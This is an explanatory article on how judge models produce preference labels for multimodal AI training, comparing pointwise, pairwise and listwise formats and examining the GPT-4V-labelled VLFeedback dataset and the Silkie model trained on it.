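# AI preference labelling for multimodal models by pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

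## What is a preference label, and how can a judge model give one?

A preference label records that one output of an AI model is better than another output for the same prompt. Developers collect many of these labels and use them to adjust a model after pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from a broad range of text and images. A multimodal model handles images, video or sound as well as text, so the prompt may be a photograph with a question about it, and the outputs two written answers. For an image generator, the prompt is text and the outputs are pictures. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test set for judge models, uses the usual format, in which each item has a prompt containing an image and a question, two answers, and a mark for the better answer. In training data, this information takes the form of a preference pair, with one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer.

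Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, contrast preference training with instruction training, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. A photograph may have no single correct caption, but someone who could not write the ideal one can usually tell which of two is better. Comparisons also let the model learn from bad answers. For example, a rejected answer that mentions an invented object shows the model what to avoid. Many of the studies in their survey aim to reduce this kind of error, called hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the picture.

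People gave the first preference labels, and their time is expensive. One dataset in the survey took 58 annotators and experts two months. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at about one dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a label from a capable model at less than one cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Random errors by many labellers partly cancel out over a large dataset. But a judge model's consistent bias, such as favouring long answers, affects every label it gives and is passed on to the model trained on those labels. Lambert adds that AI labels have not fully replaced human ones, and that large operations tend to return to using human labellers.

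*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes AI preference labelling as the developer replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer over another with the probability that a model does. The quality of the labels depends on how close the two probabilities are.

### From text judges to judges that see images

AI feedback began with text. In *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues set out to train an assistant not to help with harmful requests, without using human labels for harm. They had a model write two answers to each of many provocative prompts. They then asked a model, in a multiple-choice question, which answer better fit a given written principle. About ten such principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels normally needed. They combined the resulting labels with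 human labels for helpfulness, trained a second model on them to score answers, and used those scores to train the assistant further. Changing the aim now meant writing a new principle and rerunning the labelling, without hiring people to label again.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested AI labels in place of human labels for training a model to write summaries of Reddit posts. Human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to a baseline without preference training 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each half the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

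A judge model for multimodal work has to take the image as input too, because an answer can read well and still describe a dog that is not there. Once models such as OpenAI's GPT-4V could process images, developers used them as judges, and GPT-4V labelled an early large dataset, VLFeedback. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) then introduced a benchmark of about 4,400 images with instructions and compared the verdicts of such judges with those of people. The verdicts came in three formats: scoring evaluation, pair comparison and batch ranking. Other papers use different names for these formats, and the plainest are pointwise, pairwise and listwise.

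### The three formats on one example

Take a photograph of three bicycles against a wall. The blue one on the left has a basket. The question is "How many bicycles are there, and which one has a basket?", and a model has produced four candidates:

- A: "Three. The blue one on the left has a basket."
- B: "There are three bicycles."
- C: "Three. The green one in the middle has a basket."
- D: "Two, and neither has a basket."

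In pointwise judging, the judge receives the photograph, the question, one answer and a scale. Chen and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a study of text judges, used 1 to 7. The judge returns a number, often after a few sentences of analysis. Four separate calls might return 5 for A, 3 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D. A script then makes a preference pair from any two answers whose scores differ, which here labels five of the six possible pairs. B and C get no label because they tie, although B is merely incomplete and C is wrong.

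Ties of this sort are common. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had text judges score answers from 1 to 9. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 35%. Much of the missing information can be recovered from the model, because a judge assigns a probability to each possible score before it prints one. The average score, weighted by those probabilities, is finer than the printed number. For example, if the judge puts 0.6 on a 3 and 0.4 on a 4 for answer B, and 0.7 on a 3 and 0.3 on a 2 for answer C, the averages are 3.4 and 2.7, so the answers no longer tie. On the pairs that had tied, the averages picked the right answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

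In pairwise judging, the judge receives the photograph, the question and two answers, and names the better answer. *Judge Anything* (2025), a benchmark for judges of many kinds of media, allows the replies "first", "second" and "tie". If the judge sees A followed by B and replies "first", A becomes the chosen answer in the preference pair and B the rejected one. Judges can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. The usual remedy is to call the judge a second time with the same two answers in reverse order.

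The two calls may disagree. A developer who has only the judge's text can discard the pair or record a tie. If the judge's probabilities are available, it is better to average them across the two orders. Lee and colleagues did this by taking the probabilities of "1" and "2" in each order and matching them to the answers before averaging. If A gets 0.8 when it is first and 0.6 when it is second, the label for A over B is 0.7. This soft label preserves the judge's uncertainty for training. For weak judges, averaging the probabilities before taking a verdict is much more accurate than combining two separate verdicts. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on a standard set of text pairs, with Llama 3.1 8B choosing between a win, a loss and a tie. It was right on 56.7% of pairs when they combined the verdicts and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first. Some proprietary judges return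 only text, so developers cannot use this method with them.

In listwise judging, the judge receives all four answers in one prompt. If it names only a winner, say A, the developer gets three preference pairs, A over each of the others, but doesn't learn how B, C and D compare. In listwise ranking, the judge returns an order, say A, B, C, D, which implies all six pairs. In listwise scoring, it returns a number for every answer, say 5, 4, 2 and 1.

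A developer can sort scores into a ranking but cannot recover scores from a ranking. A ranking puts B above C whether the judge found the gap wide or hardly noticeable, and if the prompt forbids ties, as in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the judge must order even two equally good answers. Scores allow ties and show the size of each gap, so a developer can discard the doubtful pairs. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines its batch ranking as an ordering by descending scores, so two papers may both report on "ranking" after giving the judge different tasks. A listwise score also differs from a pointwise score on the same scale. Answer B might get a 3 on its own for leaving out the basket, but a 4 when the judge also sees C's false claim about the basket.

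The wording of a listwise prompt also affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested one prompt that had GPT-4o compare every pair of answers before ranking them all in the same reply, and another that asked for the ranked list directly. On a set of text answers with human labels, GPT-4o ordered 86.8% of pairs correctly with the direct prompt and 83.7% when it compared the pairs first.

The same three formats apply to image generators, but the prompt is text and the judge evaluates images. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show the judge a text prompt and several numbered images generated from it, then ask for the number of the image that matches the prompt best and has the highest overall quality.

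### How many calls each format needs

With N candidates, pointwise judging takes N calls to the judge model, and listwise judging takes one. Pairwise judging takes one call for each pair, or N(N−1)/2 calls, which doubles to N(N−1) if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

| Format | Calls for N candidates | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | N | 4 | 8 |
| Pairwise, one order | N(N−1)/2 | 6 | 28 |
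| Pairwise with order swaps | N(N−1) | 12 | 56 |
| Listwise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For 10,000 prompts with four answers each, full pairwise labelling with order swaps takes 120,000 calls. At Lambert's price of under a cent per label, that costs less than 1,200 dollars, which helps explain why developers accept it. The number of calls matters more inside a training loop. Chang and colleagues trained an image generator on groups of eight images, and one training step took 81.2 seconds with 56 pairwise questions per group and 43.6 seconds with one listwise question. Generating the images and updating the model took 41.8 seconds in both cases, so judging took about 39 seconds with pairwise questions and about 2 seconds with the listwise question.

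The number of calls is an imperfect measure of compute, since a listwise prompt is longer. But pairwise judging also requires the most reading. With eight candidates, the judge reads 112 candidates, counting repeats, when it compares every pair in both orders, and only 8 in pointwise or listwise judging.

### From labels to a trained model

One common route from labels to a better model goes through a reward model, a model that learns from preference labels to score new outputs. According to *You Only Judge Once* (2026), developers typically train it with an objective in the style of Bradley and Terry, who published their model of comparisons in 1952. The model gives every answer i a hidden score s and sets the probability that i beats j to

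$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If A scores 2, B scores 1 and D scores −1, A beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and D with probability σ(3) = 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels as probable as possible. The label "A over B" gives a penalty of −ln 0.73 = 0.31. The label "B over A" gives a larger penalty, −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards each other. The soft label of 0.7 from the order swap above would move the difference towards 0.85, where σ equals 0.7.

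Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the answering model on the preference pairs themselves. It starts from a frozen copy of the model, the reference. For each pair it asks how much more probable the chosen answer has become than it was under the reference, asks the same about the rejected answer, and rewards the gap between the two. With x for the question, I for the image, y_w for the chosen and y_l for the rejected answer, π_θ for the model in training and π_ref for the reference, the loss is

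$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, I)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, I)}\right)\right]$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the change in log-probability in place of the score. The constant β sets how strongly a given change counts. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 for every pair. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-ratio of the chosen answer to 1 and lowers that of the rejected answer to −1, the loss falls to 0.60. Standard DPO uses only which answer won, so it treats a pair scored 5 against 1 the same as a pair scored 4 against 3, unless the developer filters or weights the pairs beforehand.

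Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs a number for every output. The model produces a group of N outputs for one prompt, each output i receives a reward r_i, and the method turns the reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative one less probable, while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. The pointwise scores 5, 3, 3 and 1 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the judge had instead found the four answers nearly equal and returned 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 and 3.9, dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge these small differences, and the advantages would again be 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Chang and colleagues cite Pref-GRPO, an earlier method for image generators.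 Its developers noticed this effect and replaced the scores with each image's share of wins in pairwise comparisons. If A beats all three rivals, B beats two, C beats one and D beats none, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training now makes the incomplete answer B more probable and the false answer C less probable, whereas both had an advantage of 0 under pointwise scoring.

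### When the verdicts run in a circle

Pairwise verdicts can contradict one another. A judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle cannot occur if each answer has one fixed score, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. A single ranked list cannot contain a cycle either.

Cycles occur in practice. Tripathi and colleagues tested text answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and found cycles in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and in 7.6% with Llama 3 70B. Chang and colleagues show a case in which a multimodal judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, compared four images for one prompt and its preferences among three of them formed a cycle. They asked about every pair in both orders and added up the results, so a constant preference for the image shown first cannot be the cause.

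Even a careful judge can produce a cycle when criteria conflict. *Multi-Crit* collects a separate preference for each criterion because criteria can conflict over the same two answers. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C from best to worst on accuracy, B, C, A on completeness, and C, A, B on clarity. A judge that goes with the majority of the criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one.

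A cycle is almost useless for training. The best Bradley–Terry fit to those three labels gives all three answers the same score and every pair a probability of one half. DPO has the same problem because it uses the same formula. Pointwise scores cannot form a cycle, but that doesn't make them right. They put the answers in some order even where pairwise labels would have revealed that the judge had no consistent preference.

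### Measuring agreement

Researchers check a judge by comparing its labels with people's, and the usual measure depends on the format. For scores, it is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Chen and colleagues use Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their order. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point too high still has a perfect correlation, so *Judge Anything* also reports the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the human one.

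Pairwise verdicts are scored by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge and people pick the same winner. Accuracy depends on how ties are treated. Random guessing is right half the time when the judge must pick a winner, and a third of the time when it can also declare a tie. Wang and colleagues give half a point when the judge declares a tie but people preferred one answer.

Chen and colleagues score rankings by normalised edit distance, where lower is better. This is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the judge's list into the human list, divided by the list's length. If the human order is A, B, C, D, a judge that returns A, B, D, C is two edits away, so its distance is 0.5. A judge that returns B, C, D, A gets the same distance, even though it ranks the best answer last. The first list puts five of the six pairs of answers in the right order, and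 the second only three.

Consistency under order swap is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same winner after the two candidates change places. Measuring it requires no human labels. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) reports it alongside ordinary accuracy and a strict accuracy that counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer has an accuracy of about 50%, but its consistency and strict accuracy are both zero. High consistency alone is weak evidence that a judge is good, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Chen and colleagues also asked a judge the same question six times to see how often its reply stayed the same, which measures randomness rather than the effect of position.

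A correlation of 0.5, an accuracy of 70% and an edit distance of 0.4 cannot be compared directly, and even the same scores from the same judge can look poor or excellent depending on the measure and the test pairs. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), two models scored conversations one at a time, one model using audio and the other text. Their scores had correlations of only 0.32 and 0.28 with the study's reference scores. When the researchers converted those scores into pairwise verdicts, the two judges were right 93.6% and 90.3% of the time on easy pairs, which set a clearly good conversation against a clearly bad one. On general pairs, no model reached 70%. A rule based only on length was right on 83.2% of the easy pairs and 61.3% of the general ones. To compare formats fairly, a study has to convert every output to the same measure and test it on the same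 pairs.

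## How did GPT-4V label the first large vision-language preference dataset?

VLFeedback was the first large preference dataset for vision-language models, the multimodal models that give text answers to questions about images. *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an early version with about 80,000 instructions and used it to train a model of the same name. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) added prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and checked the labels on a larger sample. GPT-4V has long been out of date as a judge, but the dataset remains a useful example because the prompt, the code and many of the scores are public. Researchers compare newer datasets with it, and *LLaVA-Critic* (2025), which introduced an open judge model, reused its data.

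### Where the questions and answers came from

The 2024 version has 82,385 instructions about some 67,000 images, taken from ten existing collections. Two of these, SVIT and LLaVA, supplied 42,437 instructions, just over half. ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote these instructions from text descriptions of the images. Another 13,770 concern images full of text, such as documents and logos, and 8,225 are medical. The 2,127 new prompts are for red teaming, which is trying to provoke unsafe behaviour from a model. Some ask for help with the CAPTCHA tests websites use to keep out bots.

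For each instruction, Li and colleagues collected answers from at least four models picked at random from a pool of twelve. The pool contained GPT-4V and eleven open models, including Qwen-VL-Chat, which they later trained, and four versions of LLaVA. A mixed pool gives the judge answers of visibly different quality. But if the sampling was even, only about one instruction in three has an answer from Qwen-VL-Chat. Most of the pairs therefore taught Qwen-VL-Chat to prefer one model's wording over another's, when it might never have written either answer.

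GPT-4V also judged its own answers, which averaged 4.70 out of 5. The next best model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged 3.95, and the weakest, MMICL, averaged 2.35. GPT-4V was by far the strongest model in the pool, so some lead was to be expected. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards its own style and towards detailed answers may also have contributed. The scores alone don't show how much of the lead comes from better answers and how much from bias.

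One of these averages, LLaVA-1.5-13B's, is hard to explain. The model came second with 3.98 in the 2023 preprint but tenth with 3.06 in the 2024 paper, well below the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model. Its ethics average fell from 4.84 to 3.69. The red-teaming prompts are too few to have caused that fall if the sampling was even. Had the model answered all 2,127 of them and received the lowest ethics rating every time, its ethics average would still be above 4.5.

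### Twelve ratings in one reply

GPT-4V rated each answer from 1 to 5 on three aspects:

- Helpfulness: does the answer address the request and add to the user's understanding of the image?
- Visual faithfulness: does the answer match what is in the image? A 1 means "significantly inaccurate" and a 5 "highly faithful".
- Ethical considerations: is the answer safe, fair, harmless and respectful of privacy?

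Scoring each aspect separately makes a label easier to inspect. For example, a 5 for helpfulness with a 1 for faithfulness suggests that the answer made a false claim about the picture. From a single low score, a reader couldn't tell whether the answer was rude, useless or false.

To save money, Li and colleagues put the four answers and all three aspects into one prompt. The template is in the project's public code, *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023). It starts with the guidelines for each aspect, followed by the instruction and the four numbered answers. GPT-4V then had to give each answer a rating and a short rationale, first for helpfulness, then for ethics, and finally for faithfulness. Each reply therefore contained twelve ratings. This took 82,385 calls, compared with 988,620 if each answer and aspect had needed a separate call.

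GPT-4V saw all four answers to a prompt while it scored them, so this is listwise scoring. The data resemble pointwise judgments because each answer has its own scores, on a scale with a fixed description for each number. But the other three answers, and the order of the list, may have affected each rating. Li and colleagues report no test of either effect, such as rescoring a sample with one answer per prompt or with the four answers in a different order. Using the scores as absolute measures of quality therefore assumes that the other answers did not affect them.

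Rating the aspects in one prompt creates a similar problem. GPT-4V writes its reply in order, so it had already assessed an answer's helpfulness before it rated the answer's faithfulness. The two sets of ratings have nearly the same distribution, and Li and colleagues suggest that perceived helpfulness influenced the judgement of faithfulness. Across the twelve models, the average scores for the two aspects correlate at 0.98. Much of this correlation may be legitimate, because a false answer is rarely helpful and a stronger model tends to do better on both. Rating each aspect in a separate call, even for a few hundred answers, would have shown how much of the correlation came from the shared prompt.

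Two published examples suggest that GPT-4V had no settled rule for separating helpfulness from faithfulness. In one, the question was whether a clock with a white frame hung on the wall. GPT-4V judged that there was no such clock and gave the answer "yes" a 1 for faithfulness but a 5 for helpfulness, because it was direct and gave a location. In the other, the question asked for the main objects in a picture, and one answer was a cow and a calf in a barn. GPT-4V found no calf and gave that answer a 1 for both faithfulness and helpfulness.

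### From ratings to preference pairs

To build preference pairs for DPO, the project's code first averages the three ratings of each answer. With h for helpfulness, v for visual faithfulness and e for ethics, answer i gets the score

$$s_i = \frac{h_i + v_i + e_i}{3}$$

The code then goes through every pair of answers to the same instruction. The answer with the higher average becomes the chosen one, however small the gap. If the averages are equal, the code drops the pair, because DPO needs a preferred answer and a rejected one. It also skips any pair with a rating it cannot read as a number.

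Li and colleagues illustrate the process with a picture that contains a tent and an umbrella. The question is whether the tent has a red and black checkered pattern on top, but the pattern is on the umbrella. Answers A and D both say yes in full sentences, worded differently. B says no, describes the tent as yellow and white, and points out the umbrella. C is the single word "Yes." GPT-4V ranked B first for helpfulness, with A and D tied for second and C last. For faithfulness, it ranked B first and the other three tied, and for ethics all four tied. The example gives only these orderings, so the ratings below are invented to match them.

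| Answer | Helpfulness | Faithfulness | Ethics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes, full sentence | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.67 |
| B: no, it is the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| C: "Yes." | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 |
| D: yes, full sentence | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.67 |

B beats A, C and D, which gives three useful labels. A and D tie, so the code drops that pair. The other two labels, A over C and D over C, are much less useful because all three answers make the same false claim, and C loses only because it does so in one word. Training on these two pairs teaches the model that a false answer is better when it is longer.

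Standard DPO ignores the size of a win, so A's win over C by 0.33 counts as much as B's win over A by 2.33. A gap of 0.33 is the smallest possible, equal to one point on one aspect. The dataset includes the separate ratings, so a developer can rebuild the pairs, requiring a minimum gap for each, without calling the judge again.

With four answers each, 82,385 instructions would give 494,310 possible pairs. Li and colleagues report 399,400, or 81% of them. The remaining 19% or so are ties and unreadable ratings, and the share would be somewhat larger if some instructions had more than four answers. Averaging three aspects reduces the number of ties, because the average can take thirteen values while a single rating can take only five. But two answers can still tie when their ratings on individual aspects differ. An answer rated 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness has the same average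 as one rated 3 and 5 if their third ratings are equal, so the code drops the pair.

Equal weights also let a vivid but less accurate answer win. For example, an answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 2 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.00, while one rated 3, 3 and 5 averages 3.67. The less faithful answer becomes the chosen one, which is odd for a dataset meant partly to reduce hallucination. The ethics rating seldom affects the outcome, because most answers get nearly full marks for it and equal ratings cancel out when the code compares two averages. In most pairs, then, helpfulness and faithfulness each carry half the weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a plain average may not be the best way to combine the aspects.

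### How often people agreed with GPT-4V

Li and colleagues reported different rates of agreement between GPT-4V and people in their 2023 and 2024 papers. For the 2023 preprint, three people compared 100 randomly chosen pairs under the same guidelines as GPT-4V, and their average agreement with it was 83.1%. For the 2024 paper, agreement on 200 pairs was 76%, the same as the rate at which people agreed with one another. On 200 further pairs from the red-teaming prompts, people agreed with GPT-4V 71% of the time and with each other 69% of the time.

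The 76% figure is better to quote because it comes from a larger sample and has a human baseline. Sampling error is about six percentage points either way for the 76%, which is based on 200 pairs, and about seven for the 83.1%, which is based on 100, so the drop could be due to chance.

Matching the human baseline means that GPT-4V labels about as well as one person, which could still leave many labels wrong. Suppose that every pair has an answer most people would prefer, that all pairs are equally hard, and that each person independently picks the preferred answer with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is about 0.76 when p is 0.86. A judge that always picked the preferred answer would agree with each person 86% of the time. GPT-4V agreed 76% of the time, so it also picked the preferred answer in about 86% of pairs. Under these assumptions, roughly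 one label in seven is wrong, or about 56,000 across the dataset.

The clock and cow examples come from a set of cases in which every human annotator disagreed with GPT-4V. All of them thought the white-framed clock was there, so the dataset trains the model to deny an object that is in the picture. For the barn picture, GPT-4V preferred a long, rambling answer that breaks off mid-sentence to a short one about a cow and a calf. The annotators found hallucinations in the long answer, including tags on the cows' ears. GPT-4V identified one error, the claim that the photograph was black and white, but still rated the answer 4 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness.

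Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are. A pool that runs from GPT-4V down to MMICL produces many pairs in which one response is clearly better, and almost any judge would get those right. Li and colleagues do not break the 76% down by score gap, so agreement on close pairs, which the code also keeps, is unknown and could be well below 76%.

### What the labels cost

Li and colleagues give the cost as 0.0003 dollars per aspect for each answer. Each sample has four answers rated on three aspects, so its twelve ratings cost 0.0036 dollars, which they round to 0.004. At the rounded price, labelling the full dataset would have cost about 330 dollars, or less than a tenth of a cent per preference pair. That is very little for 82,385 calls that each processed an image and returned twelve written rationales, and the paper doesn't break down the cost.

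The paper also describes this price as about 1/45 of the cost of human labelling, based on LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier dataset labelled by people. This doesn't match the paper's table, which lists $0.50 per sample for LLaVA-RLHF and $0.004 for VLFeedback, a ratio of 1/125. For 1/45 to be right, a human label would have to cost 18 cents. Even 1/125 isn't a like-for-like comparison, because a VLFeedback sample covers four answers on three aspects, while the table lists only visual faithfulness for LLaVA-RLHF.

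The labels came from a proprietary model, and the project page, *VLFeedback and Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), limits the data to non-commercial research and to uses that GPT-4's licence allows.

### What training on the labels did

Li and colleagues made Silkie by training Qwen-VL-Chat, a model with about seven billion parameters, on the preference pairs with DPO. They went through the data three times and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training took less than 20 hours on 16 GPUs.

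They also trained three comparison models. For "longest as best", they ignored GPT-4V's ratings and always preferred the longest answer over a random shorter one. For "GPT-4V as best", they always preferred GPT-4V's answer over one from another model. For the third, they trained Qwen-VL-Chat to reproduce GPT-4V's answers, without using pairs. Higher is better in every column.

| Training of Qwen-VL-Chat | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | MathVista | MMMU |
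|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1439.1 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| DPO, longest as best | 1333.5 | 343.6 | 2.73 | 46.8 | 37.4 | 34.2 |
| DPO, GPT-4V as best | 1210.0 | 248.6 | 2.76 | 45.9 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 333.6 | 3.30 | 50.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| DPO on GPT-4V's ratings (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |

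MME consists of yes-or-no questions. Its perception section covers tasks such as counting objects and reading text, and its cognition section covers arithmetic, translation and code. MMHal-Bench tests for hallucination with 96 questions, and MM-Vet tests several skills in combination. MathVista contains mathematical problems with images, and MMMU contains college-level problems with images.

Silkie beat its base model on all six measures, and no other model in the table did. On MME, it gained 7.0% on perception and 9.5% on cognition. (The paper gives 6.9% for perception, which matches the slightly higher base score in the 2023 preprint.) These gains are the most convincing because MME's correct answers are fixed in advance. GPT-4 graded MMHal-Bench and MM-Vet, so higher scores there may partly reflect Silkie having learned the preferences of a closely related judge. The gain on MMHal-Bench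 is also small, at 0.13 points over 96 questions.

Both models trained on the simple rules scored below the base model on every measure except MM-Vet. They also overfitted, with the gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected answers widening as they learned to apply the rule. If GPT-4V's ratings had only picked out the longest answer or GPT-4V's own, the rules should have worked about as well as the ratings, so these results are good evidence that the ratings contain more information than length or authorship. The ratings may still be biased towards long answers, which Li and colleagues list among the limitations of their work.

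The "GPT-4V as best" result also needs care. Its MME perception score fell from 1460.9 in the 2023 preprint, slightly above the base model, to 1210.0 a year later. Li and colleagues attribute the poor MME results to detailed replies that ignored the required yes-or-no format, so the low score reflects failure to follow instructions at least as much as poor perception. They do not explain why the score changed so much between versions.

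Fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers is the strongest alternative to training on its ratings. It beat Silkie on perception, MMHal-Bench and MM-Vet, but lost on cognition, MathVista and MMMU, where it also fell below the base model. A developer who cared only about the hallucination score would have done better to train on the answers and skip the ratings. However, the advantage of using GPT-4V's answers may depend on what they are compared with. *RLHF-V* (2024) made a similar comparison with a model trained on people's corrections of hallucinated answers. On its version of the MMHal-Bench measure, where lower is better, that model scored 52.1 and one tuned on GPT-4V's responses scored 62.5. The gap was wider in human evaluation of hallucinated objects, at 21.9 against 45.2.

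The safety results show that a small part of a dataset can have little effect when a model trains on the whole. Red-teaming prompts make up 2.6% of VLFeedback, and training on the full dataset made no significant difference to safety. When Li and colleagues trained on the red-teaming part alone, the average score on a safety test rose from 5.71 to 7.19 out of 10. The score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, rose from 2.14 to 5.31. GPT-4V graded this test as well.

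DPO on VLFeedback also improved two other models, both versions of LLaVA-Next. The version built on Vicuna improved on five of six benchmarks. The paper claims the same for the version built on Mistral, but one of those five scores stayed at 71.7, so it improved on only four. Both versions scored slightly lower on MMMU.

### AI labels against 1,400 human ones

Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4V's labels with human ones by training Qwen-VL-Chat separately on two sets of equal size. One set was the 1,400 human-labelled examples from *RLHF-V*. The other used 1,400 randomly chosen VLFeedback prompts, pairing the highest-ranked answer to each with the lowest-ranked one. The table gives the change from the base model.

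| Training data | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 human-labelled examples | +2.67% | −3.84% | +1.04% | −8.75% |
| 1,400 VLFeedback pairs | +7.58% | 0 | 0 | +2.19% |

Li and colleagues conclude that AI labels improve a model more consistently than human labels, but the two datasets differ in much more than who labelled them. The human-labelled examples all target hallucination, and the model trained on them did slightly better on the hallucination test. The VLFeedback prompts cover many subjects, as do the benchmarks on which the model trained on VLFeedback did better. A fair test of the labeller would have people and GPT-4V label the same answers, then train one model on each set of labels.

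The small experiment may be more useful for deciding which pairs to keep. With 1,400 pairs, perception rose by 7.58%, more than Silkie gained from the entire dataset, and MM-Vet rose to about 46.7. In a separate test of dataset size, Li and colleagues trained on a fifth of VLFeedback, which had more than ten times as many prompts. MM-Vet reached only 45.1, just below the base model, compared with 49.9 when they used all the data. One difference is that the small set contained only the pair with the widest rating gap for each prompt, while the larger one also included pairs with similar ratings, such as a false sentence preferred over a false "Yes." The length of training also differed, so this doesn't prove that close pairs do harm. Comparing training on wide-gap pairs with training on the same number of narrow-gap pairs, for the same number of steps, would test this, and the published ratings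 are enough to build both sets.

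## Which judging format agrees best with people?

GPT-4V labelled VLFeedback by scoring four answers in one prompt. In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4V in all three formats. They concluded that its judgements were close to people's when it compared two answers, but much less so when it scored one answer or ranked several. Researchers still cite this result as a reason to use pairwise judging. Newer studies partly support it, but the pairwise advantage they find is often only a few percentage points and sometimes disappears.

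### GPT-4V in three formats

Chen and colleagues took 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 existing datasets. The images include photographs, charts, infographics, web pages, mathematical figures and AI-generated pictures. Six models (GPT-4V, Gemini, CogVLM, Qwen-VL-Max and two versions of LLaVA) produced about 17,000 answers, which the researchers split into three non-overlapping groups, one for each format. The scoring test had 5,883 items, the pairwise test 8,256 and the ranking test 1,470.

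Six of the paper's authors labelled the answers independently and were told to ignore an answer's length and position. The team compared these labels with the verdicts of eleven judge models. The table gives the averages for GPT-4V and Google's Gemini, along with the result of random guessing. For rankings, the random figure is the average distance over all 24 possible orders of four answers.

| Format and measure | GPT-4V | Gemini | Random guessing |
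|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise: correlation (higher is better) | 0.490 | 0.304 | 0 |
| Pairwise with ties: accuracy (higher is better) | 0.636 | 0.509 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise without ties: accuracy (higher is better) | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.50 |
| Listwise: edit distance (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.432 | 0.66 |

Comparing judges within a row is sound, because they assessed the same answers and were scored with the same measure. GPT-4V had the best result in every row, although CogVLM is missing from the last one because it could not produce full rankings. Comparing tasks within one format is also reasonable. For example, GPT-4V ranked answers about computer-generated pictures almost exactly as people did, with an edit distance of 0.07, but its distance for web pages was 0.60, barely better than random.

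Comparing figures down a column doesn't show which format is best, because the formats were tested on different answers and with different measures. Which tasks are hard also depends on the format. On mathematics, GPT-4V's scores correlated with people's at 0.606, well above its average, but its pairwise accuracy with ties was 0.564, well below its average.

### Putting the results on a similar footing

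After a rough adjustment for chance, listwise judging was no worse than pairwise judging with ties. GPT-4V's ranking edit distance of 0.361 and pairwise accuracy of 0.636 are each 45% of the way from random guessing to a perfect result. Gemini got 34% of the way with rankings and 26% with pairs.

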